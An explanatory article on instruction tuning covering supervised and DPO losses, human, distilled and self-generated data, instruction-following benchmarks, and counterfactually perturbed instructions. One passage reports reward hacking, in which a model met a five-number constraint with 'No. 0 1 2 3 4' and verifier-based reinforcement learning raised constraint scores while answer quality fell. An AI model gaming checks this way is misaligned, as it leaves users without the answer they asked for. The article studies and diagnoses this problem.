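# Counterfactually perturbed instructions and self-generated datasets in instruction tuning

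## What is instruction tuning, and where does its data come from?

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Developers then train the model on a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to follow instructions. Writing that collection by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to write less of it by hand. One way is to make a small edit to an existing instruction so that a different response becomes correct. Another is to have a language model write new tasks and answer them.

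### From continuing text to answering

A pretrained model continues an instruction as if it were the opening of a document. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as text completers, whose training objective does not match the goal of following instructions. Given the instruction "Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 polite words", a pretrained model could plausibly continue with a leave request, a second request of the same kind, or a forum thread about difficult supervisors.

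Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) measured the problem in *Self-Instruct* by giving GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, 119 language tasks described in words, without examples. GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where an answer should end. It scored 6.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which rates how similar two texts are by their longest common subsequence of words. Instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 scored between 37.9 and 51.6, depending on the training data. The 6.8 probably understates what GPT-3 could do, since T5-LM, an untuned model about a sixteenth of its size, scored 25.7.

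A training example has an instruction, sometimes an input that the instruction applies to, and a response. The boundary between instruction and input is loose. An essay topic can be part of the instruction, as in "write an essay about school safety", or "school safety" can be the input to "write an essay about the following topic". Of the 82,439 examples that Wang and colleagues generated, 35,878 had no input. The leave request also needs no input, and a good response to it might be "Dear Dr. Lee, may I please take Friday off for a family matter? Thank you very much for considering this."

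### The supervised loss

The standard way to train on such examples is to raise the probability that the model gives to the response, one token at a time. Write $x_i$ for the instruction and input of example $i$, and $y_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of its response. The loss, which training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

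where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. For a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11)/3, or about 0.34. Each prediction depends on the correct earlier tokens from the training data, even where the model itself would have written something else.

The loss excludes the instruction's tokens, so the model reads them but is not trained to predict them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) applies the same rule to multi-turn conversations, computing loss only on the assistant's turns. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model should learn to respond to prompts, and that computing loss on them wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorize them.

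That convention is open to doubt. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed counting the instruction's tokens in the loss as well. Chatterjee and colleagues then trained five models on three datasets, varying the weights on the instruction and on the response from 0 to 1. The conventional setting never gave the best average score in any of the 15 combinations, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. Part of that gain comes from selection, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks that measured the gain. Full weight on both parts was best in only one combination. Of the five benchmarks, IFEval had the highest average best weight on the instruction, at 0.48. This result bears directly on whether a model attends to its instructions, because IFEval tests compliance with explicit requirements.

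### Preference pairs and DPO

The supervised loss uses only good responses, so it never marks a particular response as wrong. This leaves out near misses, which are what matters for many instructions. For example, this reply to the leave instruction asks for leave in exactly 20 words but isn't polite in the intended sense: "Hey Lee, okay if I skip Friday? Family stuff came up. I'll catch up on everything Monday, promise. Thanks loads!"

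It and the earlier reply form a preference pair, which is two responses to one instruction with one marked as better. The marking can be done by people or by a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a response satisfies a requirement. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) sampled responses from five models and paired a response that met every requirement with one that violated at least one. They obtained pairs for 31,751 prompts.

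Developers used to learn from such pairs in two steps. They trained a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, begins from the known solution of the two-step problem. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to instruction $x$, the best model gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from it. Solving for the reward gives

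$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalizing term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the instruction, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same instruction. DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that one response beats another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of that difference. Write $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response $y$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

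$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training has raised the log-probability of the polite reply by 2 and lowered that of the casual one by 3, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 5) \approx 0.47$, down from 0.69 at the start.

Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss formula depends only on the difference between the two terms, so the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected response falls faster.

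### Who writes the data

Neither loss depends on who wrote the text, and developers use text from three kinds of author. The first is people. LIMA, a small dataset that Chatterjee and colleagues used, has about 1,000 pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, plus some that its makers wrote by hand. Human data is expensive, and Wang and colleagues add that it tends toward tasks already popular in language research, leaving out much of what users ask for.

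A stronger model, the teacher, can write the data instead, and the result is called distilled data. The 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had already been instruction-tuned. Data is called self-generated when the model that will be trained on it writes it. Wang and colleagues had plain GPT-3 generate about 52,000 instructions with responses, starting from 175 human-written seed tasks, and then tuned GPT-3 on them.

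Common labels blur this distinction. Alpaca adopted the central idea of Self-Instruct, and people often call datasets like it "self-instruct" data, but the models that train on Alpaca are not the model that wrote it. Data is also not self-generated just because the model that wrote it and the model trained on it belong to the same family. *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 to write about 119,000 complex instructions and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 on them, which is distillation from a larger model to a smaller one.

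The difference matters for any claim that a model has improved itself. A teacher can pass on knowledge and habits that the student never had, whereas a model that trains on its own text can draw only on its earlier training, the seed tasks and the filters. Wang and colleagues tested part of this by keeping GPT-3's instructions and inputs but having a stronger model, InstructGPT-003, rewrite all the responses. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on the rewritten set than after training on its own. They describe training on the rewritten set as distillation.

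### One request, two ways to extend it

Suppose a developer has the leave instruction and its polite response, and wants more data. Changing one word gives "Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 casual words". The topic and length limit stay the same, but the casual reply to Dr. Lee is now correct and the polite one is wrong. This edit is a counterfactual perturbation, a small change to an instruction that alters which responses are correct. The original and edited instructions form a minimal pair. A model that has learned to answer every leave request politely will get the edited instruction wrong. *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (2024) uses GPT-4 to make such edits, instructing it to revise only what the change requires.

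The other way is to show a model a few existing tasks and have it invent one that has nothing to do with supervisors or leave. In one task that GPT-3 generated for Wang and colleagues, the response is a letter from a pet complaining to its owner about a lack of affection. Unlike a minimal pair, a new task like this adds subject matter and so widens the range of what the model practices, but it does little to test whether the model would notice a single changed word.

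### How researchers score instruction following

Each separate requirement in an instruction is a constraint, and constraints differ in how they can be checked. For the leave request, a short program can count to 20, but a person or an AI model has to judge whether a sentence is polite.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a benchmark limited to instructions that a program can check. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword or output in the JSON data format. The prompt-level score counts a prompt only if the response meets all its constraints, and the instruction-level score counts each constraint separately. In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level. An exact check can reject a correct response, for example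 one that ends with the required phrase but puts it in bold. IFEval therefore also reports a "loose" score, which repeats the check after removing formatting marks and the first or last line. This accepts some correct responses that the exact check rejects, but also some incorrect ones, such as a response that meets a word limit only after a line is removed.

Models soon did well on these 25 constraint types without becoming equally good at others, so Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types. *STAIF* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scores 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench, at prompt level with strict checking. Overfitting to IFEval explains some of this drop, but Pyatkin and colleagues also deliberately chose harder constraints.

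The main weakness of program checks is that they don't cover the task itself. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe a case where DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Judge models rated this response 2.00 out of 10 as an answer to the request, compared with 9.33 for the same model's response without the constraint.

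Training on the checking program's results makes the problem worse. Across five model configurations, reinforcement learning with those results as the reward raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9%, but rated quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Some loss of quality is expected when a constraint is awkward, but much of this loss was avoidable. When Yoon and colleagues changed the reward to favor responses that were also likely answers to the request without the constraint, quality held at 4.59, though constraint satisfaction rose less, to 34.6%.

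To check constraints on tone, content and style, researchers use a judge model, a language model that reads the response and decides whether it meets each constraint. *FollowBench* (2023) starts from a simple instruction and adds up to five constraints, one at a time. It checks them with rules where those suffice and with a judge model elsewhere, then reports both the share of instructions with every constraint met and the share of individual constraints met. CFBench, as *LIFT* (2026) describes it, scores responses to 1,000 Chinese prompts against checklists that rank the requirements by priority. These scores depend on the judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) runs FollowBench with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so its figures cannot safely be compared with those from a different judge.

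*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 842 instructions with human-checked labels. It scored each judge on how well its ranking of several responses agreed with the labels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, while people who had not worked on the labels scored 0.755. Most open models scored below 0.4. The judges' main weakness was missing violations. On F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 for constraints that responses met and 0.681 for constraints that they broke. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.882 and 0.496. The first score in each pair is inflated because responses met about three quarters of the constraints, so a judge that approved everything would usually be right. Stronger judges have appeared since, but Wen and colleagues also found that responses from stronger models were harder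 to judge.

Judges did worst on constraints of style, such as "polite", and constraints of situation. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may be part of the reason. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a later test of judges, adds a third label for constraints that a response only partly meets.

Human ratings remain the standard for the other two methods, but they are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues asked the people who wrote 252 new instructions to grade the responses from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid). Agreement between raters was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained students who labeled data for Wen and colleagues judged a narrower question, whether a response met one given constraint, and still reached only 0.67 on the first pass. Two annotators then reviewed each claim that one response was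 better than another. Both accepted only 71.2% of the claims, and the benchmark leaves out the rest.

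## Do instruction-tuned models act on what the instruction says?

A model can give the right response without using the instruction. For example, it may answer every leave request politely, including when the user asks for a polite reply. To test how much the instruction matters, researchers change it, remove it, or ask for something the model would not normally do, and see whether the response changes. Small models of the early 2020s often did nearly as well without meaningful instructions. Leading models in 2026 follow most instructions, including most that conflict with their usual behavior, but they do noticeably worse on these than on the rest.

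### Training with the meaning removed

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested how much a model gains from the wording of its training instructions. They used NatInst-V2, a collection of language tasks that each have a written definition and some worked examples. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on part of the collection and tested it on tasks it had not seen.

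One experiment simplified the task definitions. Classification tasks kept only the list of possible labels, and free-text tasks had no definition. Another experiment kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with a misleading one, whose answer had the right form but the wrong content. In both experiments, the models nearly matched those trained on the original instructions. Untuned T5 scored 22 on ROUGE-L, and tuning raised this to about 46 even with simplified definitions or misleading examples. The misleading examples began to lower scores slightly only when the training data reached 200 items per task.

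On classification tasks, much of the gain came from learning the answer format. Before tuning, only 27% of T5's answers were among the permitted labels. After training on one example per task, 97% were, and accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by picking a permitted label at random. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models also learned something beyond the format.

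The experiment shows only that a model can manage without the full definitions, not that tuned models ignore them, because the models trained on simplified definitions were also tested with simplified definitions. Two correct worked examples accompanied each definition, and a model could often infer the task from those. Kung and Peng ran a more direct test on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on the dataset of the same name. When they simplified the definitions at test time only, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca was using them. Their results are good evidence that a benchmark gain can come from format alone. However, they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and none trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, so we can infer little about later, larger models.

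Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, had already given models misleading prompts. Their main task was to decide whether one text follows from another. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% both when the prompt asked whether the conclusion was justified and when it asked whether the text was grammatically correct. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that judged the grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ had apparently learned to treat two texts and a yes-or-no question as a question about inference. It still did better on average with proper instructions than with irrelevant or misleading ones.

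### Reward models and judges

Reward models and judge models also need to use the instruction, because their scores can determine what other models learn. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models with Contrast Instructions, a test made of pairs of similar instructions with different correct answers. In one pair, the first instruction asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

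The researchers found these pairs in existing datasets, so the two instructions often differ by more than one edit. They used a model to turn each instruction into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They kept pairs that scored between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the instructions looked alike but were unlikely to mean the same thing.

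Write $R(I, r)$ for the reward that a model gives to response $r$ under instruction $I$, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the correct responses to $I_A$ and $I_B$. The test makes two comparisons:

$$R(I_A, r_A) > R(I_A, r_B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(I_A, r_A) > R(I_B, r_A)$$

The left-hand comparison changes the response, and the right-hand one changes the instruction. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B got 53.6% of the response comparisons and 49.4% of the instruction comparisons right; guessing would get 50%. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, got 82.8% and 81.7% right.

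The way reward models are trained makes the 49.4% result less surprising. They train on pairs of responses to the same instruction, so any part of the score that depends only on the instruction cancels out, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. Training therefore does not determine how scores under different instructions should compare. This does not explain why the models preferred the answer to the wrong question 46.4% of the time. A likely reason is that both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the instruction, so a reward model can learn which text people like without learning to detect whether the text answers the instruction.

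*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu et al., 2023) found similar problems in judge models. In one part of its benchmark, LLMBar, the judge chooses between a plain response that follows the instruction and a more polished one that answers a related but different instruction. GPT-4 chose correctly 64.2% of the time with a basic prompt, and 85.4% when the researchers gave it rules for judging and had it write its own criteria and answer first. Two reward models scored 17.9% and 38.1%. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept cases that had fooled ChatGPT-based judges.

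Another test covered negation by adding a prefix that asked for an unhelpful response, which reversed the correct choice. Without the prefix, GPT-4, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 were all right at least 99% of the time. With it, GPT-4 scored 97.5%, ChatGPT 20.3% and LLaMA 2 5.9%. ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 usually kept choosing the helpful response. Writing out an explanation before choosing could lower accuracy. An earlier version of ChatGPT fell from 84.7% to 29.7% when it did this, because its explanations often left out the negation.

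GPT-4 had more trouble with an unusual premise. It was given sums in base 9, where 75 + 48 is 134, and had to choose between a correct solution and one that used ordinary base-10 arithmetic. It chose correctly only 21.3% of the time. GPT-4 was also unreliable at checking the same problems in base 10, where it scored 63.9%, but a score far below 50% means it usually chose the familiar arithmetic over what the instruction specified. The score rose to 93.5% when GPT-4 wrote criteria and solved the problem itself before judging.

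### Instructions that oppose a model's habits

More recent tests use instructions to do things that models' training discourages. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,012 such questions for *Inverse IFEval*, half in English and half in Chinese. They created eight types of request by reversing conventions common in instruction-tuning data, such as tidy formatting and correct answers. The table gives an example of each, with English scores for the best model overall, OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, and the worst, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

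| Type | Example | o3 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 57 | 27 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third | 88 | 14 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 83 | 76 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or multiple paragraphs | 68 | 16 |
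| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right | 79 | 14 |
| Instructional induction | Say how far two runners go on a 400-meter path, with their speeds as a distraction | 71 | 38 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Ignore several withdrawn questions and answer the last one | 85 | 40 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a passage that says H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles* | 82 | 46 |

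Overall, o3 scored 75.7, GPT-5 at high effort 73.7 and the Qwen model 30.4. A larger Qwen3 model without extended reasoning ranked 5th on IFEval, which tests ordinary constraints, but 15th on this benchmark.

Some of the failures are debatable. In question correction, the model isn't told to look for a flaw, so choosing the nearest option could count as doing what the question asks. In one formatting case, the prompt ruled out bullet points and the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote a numbered list, which the researchers marked as a failure. Other failures are clear. For example, a model from ByteDance's Doubao series was told to get only one of five simple questions right and answered all five correctly.

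In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied a related ability they call counterfactual instruction following. By "counterfactual" they mean contrary to what the model normally does, not a small edit to an instruction. They told models to answer school math problems as either a strong or a weak math student. The weak student's description called for realistic mistakes and listed typical difficulties, such as careless arithmetic and second-guessing.

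| Model | Accuracy with no persona | Accuracy as a weak student |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% |

When Senthil Kumar and colleagues asked each model to review its answer against the weak-student persona and revise it, Claude's accuracy fell to 27%, while o1's stayed at 99%. The instruction doesn't imply an exact score, since a weak student can still get an easy problem right, but 99% doesn't fit a student who makes realistic mistakes. Claude's improvement didn't hold when the persona also included a race, and its accuracy after revision went back up to between 88% and 91%.

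Before settling on these long descriptions, the researchers tried a minimal pair of single sentences, which differed only in the word that put the student's math above or below average. The two sentences produced identical outputs.

### How leading models did in 2026

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary instructions than requests for deliberate typos or bad arithmetic. In its coding tasks, 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to follow rules about matters such as code style and tool use. Because a model that obeys a rule might have done the same thing anyway, the researchers reran tasks with a rule withheld to see what models did by default. Where they lacked this evidence, they labeled the rule by their own judgment.

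Every model did worse on rules that opposed the defaults. Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% on all rules and from 66.1% to 78.6% on the opposing rules, with an average gap of 5.8 points. That gap understates the difference, because the opposing rules make up about half of the results in the overall figure. Accuracy was roughly 72% on the opposing rules and 84% on the rest.

The 72% is also the best evidence that these models act on instructions. The rules call for something models don't usually do unprompted, so coincidence can't explain most of the compliance. The exact figures are less certain than the direction, because another model, GPT-5.2, helped decide nearly 87% of the verdicts.

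Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test for formatting in *ReFormBench*. They recorded how each model answered a question with no formatting requirements, then gave it instructions that reversed some of its formatting choices, such as forbidding lists where it had used one. Each instruction had three requirements, and the same reversal appeared in several instructions with different requirements alongside it. A model got credit for a reversal only if it made it every time.

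Kimi K3, the best of ten models, did this for 80.2% of single reversals, 63.9% of pairs and 50.0% of sets of three. GPT-5.6 Sol came second on sets of three, with 46.4%. If failures were independent, an 80% success rate on single reversals would give about 51% on sets of three (0.8 cubed), so the drop doesn't show that reversals interfere with one another. The researchers discarded the easiest instructions, so these rates are lower than they would be in everyday use.

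Models also make errors when prompts change in ordinary ways. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) extends IFEval with near-identical versions of each prompt and counts a prompt only if the model gets every version right. The most reliable open model scored 92.1% on the original prompts and 71.0% on sets of ten versions. On sets of four, it scored 88.9% when only the wording changed and 80.6% when the task or its constraints changed. The weakest open model scored 41.4% and 34.2% on the same two kinds of sets. Some of the changed constraints may have been harder to follow, so the gap may not come entirely from models failing to notice the change.

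### Habit or failure to read?

Models may, however, process these instructions correctly and still default to strongly learned behavior. Webson and Pavlick similarly noted that a person may understand an instruction and still fail, because the task is too hard or because they choose to ignore the instruction.

Responses that show the influence of the instruction and then depart from it give the most direct support for the habit explanation. As the weak student, o1 wrote hesitant reasoning with arithmetic slips, then corrected them and gave the right answer. A judge model scored the contrast between its strong and weak students at 2.7, on a scale from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). The persona had clearly affected the text, and Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that training to correct mistakes undid its effect on the answer. In a comparable case from *Inverse IFEval*, Claude 4 Opus worked out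 that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, saw that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams. *Absurd World* (2026) cites work in which models stated rules correctly and then broke them, and its own tests found failures that arose specifically when explicit rules contradicted learned expectations.

Models can also often follow instructions that they fail to follow at first. When *Inverse IFEval* sampled 32 responses to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher. Extended reasoning raised the largest Qwen3 model's English score from 40.3 to 54.2. These results rule out a simple lack of ability in many cases, but they don't show that habit caused the failures, because a model that had overlooked part of the instruction would also benefit from more attempts or longer reasoning.

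Reasoning can also strengthen a habit. On question correction, the same Qwen3 model scored 34.8 without extended reasoning and 5.9 with it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that replace a simple but unusual problem with a familiar but more complicated one.

Habit can't explain every failure. The question about additive colors is as ordinary as the one about subtractive colors, so a reward model that accepts the wrong answer has made too little use of the instruction. The weaker LLMBar judges are harder to classify, since a preference for helpful responses and a failure to register the negation would lead to the same choice. In figures from Huang and colleagues, the 2026 coding models broke about 28% of the rules that opposed their defaults and 16% of the others. If the two groups of rules were otherwise equally difficult, opposition to defaults would account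 for roughly 12 of those 28 percentage points, and whatever makes models miss rules in general would account for the rest.

Habit causes some failures in strong models, though it is probably not the main cause in everyday coding work. These still count as failures, since someone who asks for a casual leave request and gets a polite one has the wrong message. *Inverse IFEval* attributes the habits to instruction tuning, because the people who write training responses keep to standard formats and correct answers, and are rarely asked for anything else. That is plausible, but the paper does not compare models before and after tuning, or test whether changing the data weakens the habits.

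## What is a counterfactual perturbation, and why might training on it help?

Researchers hope that training on counterfactual perturbations, such as the change from "polite" to "casual" in the leave request, will make a model rely on the instruction instead of cues in the text around it. The idea comes from earlier work on text classification, where results were mixed.

### Response sets

The response set of an instruction $x$, written $S(x)$, is the set of all responses that satisfy it. An edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ is a paraphrase if $S(x') = S(x)$ and a counterfactual perturbation if $S(x') \neq S(x)$. For example, "In 20 polite words, request leave from my supervisor" rearranges most of the original leave request but has the same response set, so it is a paraphrase. Changing "20" to "30" alters only one word, but it is a counterfactual perturbation because every response that used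 to be correct becomes wrong.

When two response sets differ, one may contain the other, they may partly overlap, or they may be disjoint (share no responses). *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* builds its training data around these three relations. The table shows how common edits to "Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 polite words" produce them.

| Edit | Edited instruction | New response set |
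|---|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 polite words and mention Friday | Lies inside the old set |
| Remove a constraint | Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 words | Contains the old set |
| Replace a constraint | Ask my supervisor for leave politely, without the word "please" | Partly overlaps the old set |
| Replace a constraint | Ask my supervisor for leave in 30 polite words | Disjoint from the old set |
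| Negate a constraint | Ask my supervisor for leave politely, in any number of words except 20 | Disjoint from the old set |

Adding a constraint can only shrink the response set, and removing one can only enlarge it. Negating one constraint and keeping the rest always gives a disjoint set. Replacing a constraint can produce any of the three relations. Some edits that look substantial leave the response set unchanged. For example, adding "use fewer than 200 words" to a request for 20 words is a paraphrase by this definition.

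The relation between the original and edited instructions determines whether the old response can be used as an example of a wrong answer. The 20-word reply to Dr. Lee, which politely asks for Friday off, is wrong if the edit changes the length to 30 words, but still right if the edit removes the tone requirement or adds a mention of Friday. A developer who assumes that every edit invalidates the old response will mark some correct responses as wrong. When constraints are vague, the relation is uncertain, because one reader might find a message both polite and casual and another might not.

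The word "counterfactual" also has other meanings in this field. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) uses it for data that contradicts what a model already knows, made by reversing true-or-false answers or by having GPT-4o invent a different answer and a background passage to support it. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) uses it for deliberately wrong responses, such as a list of disadvantages when the prompt asked for advantages. A counterfactual perturbation involves no falsehood, because both instructions in a minimal pair are ordinary requests, each with its own correct response. The edited instruction is something the user might have asked instead.

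### The shortcut argument

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 news articles, each with the instruction "Summarize this article" and a summary. A model can do well on this data by summarizing anything that looks like news, because nothing in the training penalizes it for ignoring the instruction. The article is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right response even if the model doesn't understand the instruction.

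Suppose each article also appears with a second instruction, "List only the names of the people in this article", and a list as the response. A model that ignores instructions uses only the article, so it responds the same way in both cases. No response is both a good summary and a bare list of names, so the model can be right in at most one case.

The supervised loss measures how strong this pressure is. If each article has one summary and one list in the training data, a model that ignores the instruction does best by giving each a probability of one half. Its loss is then at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per response, which a model that uses the instruction can avoid. Most of this extra loss falls on the first few tokens, because once a list has begun, the model can tell from the earlier tokens that it is writing a list. Averaged over a response of 100 tokens, the extra loss is only about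 0.007 per token.

The argument also depends on the two response sets being disjoint. If the instructions are "Ask for leave in 20 polite words" and "Ask for leave in polite words", a model that always uses 20 polite words can satisfy both without distinguishing between them.

The two news instructions have little wording in common, so a model could tell them apart by the first word alone. *MUFFIN* (2023) builds a dataset of this kind, with several different tasks for each input. A minimal pair is more demanding. If "polite" and "casual" are the only words that differ, a model that misses that word can get at most one of the two right.

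### Where the idea came from

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied this reasoning to text classification. They paid crowd workers to edit each text so that a different label applied, while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. In one film review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The original and edited texts together form the counterfactually augmented data.

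A simple word-based classifier trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews scored 85.1% on ordinary reviews but only 54.3% on edited ones, where guessing would get about 50%. The same classifier trained on 1,700 reviews and their edited versions scored 83.7% on ordinary reviews and 87.3% on edited ones. From the ordinary data, the classifier had learned to treat irrelevant words, such as "horror", as signs of a negative review. The workers who edited the reviews left these words alone, so each word appeared with both labels in the combined data and no longer predicted either one.

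The gains extended to other kinds of text. BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 5.1 percentage points higher on Amazon data, 3.6 points higher on Twitter data and 4.1 points higher on Yelp data when trained on the augmented reviews than when trained on the same number of ordinary ones.

The second task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, contains a strong shortcut. A model that sees only the hypothesis can get 69% right, about twice the score from always choosing the most common label. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit the premises but not the hypotheses, so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels. They also collected edits to the hypotheses.

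After training on the augmented data, the hypothesis-only model scored 44%. Some of that drop came from having less data, since the model scored 60.2% after training on an equally small set of ordinary pairs. The other 16 points are evidence that the edits weakened the shortcut. The fixed hypothesis corresponds to the news article, and the premise corresponds to the instruction.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used similar edits for testing. Experts, usually the dataset's creators, made small edits to test examples that typically changed the correct answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example in it right.

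They did this for ten datasets. On DROP, which asks numerical questions about a passage, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original examples to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with 77.8% consistency. When the researchers took four of the tests themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits did not make the examples much harder for people.

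Gardner and colleagues formally define a contrast set as a sample of inputs within some distance of the original, but they leave the distance to expert judgment. A "small" edit to an instruction is just as loosely defined. They also warn that passing a contrast set proves little, because it contains only a few of the possible edits.

### When edited data did not help

*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) compared training on edited questions with training on new ones, given the same budget. Crowd workers expanded about 4,000 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset into 17,000 by editing them. Training on the edited questions gave better models when an edit cost no more than about 60% as much as a new question. When an edit cost as much as a new question, the two kinds of data were about equally good.

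Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran a similar comparison on inference. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three sets:

- the 8,300 original and edited pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs
- the 1,700 original pairs without the edits.

They then tested the models on MNLI, which has the same task but more varied text. Models trained on the augmented set did better than those trained on only the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the ordinary set of the same size, likely because edited examples repeat most of the original text. The augmented set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

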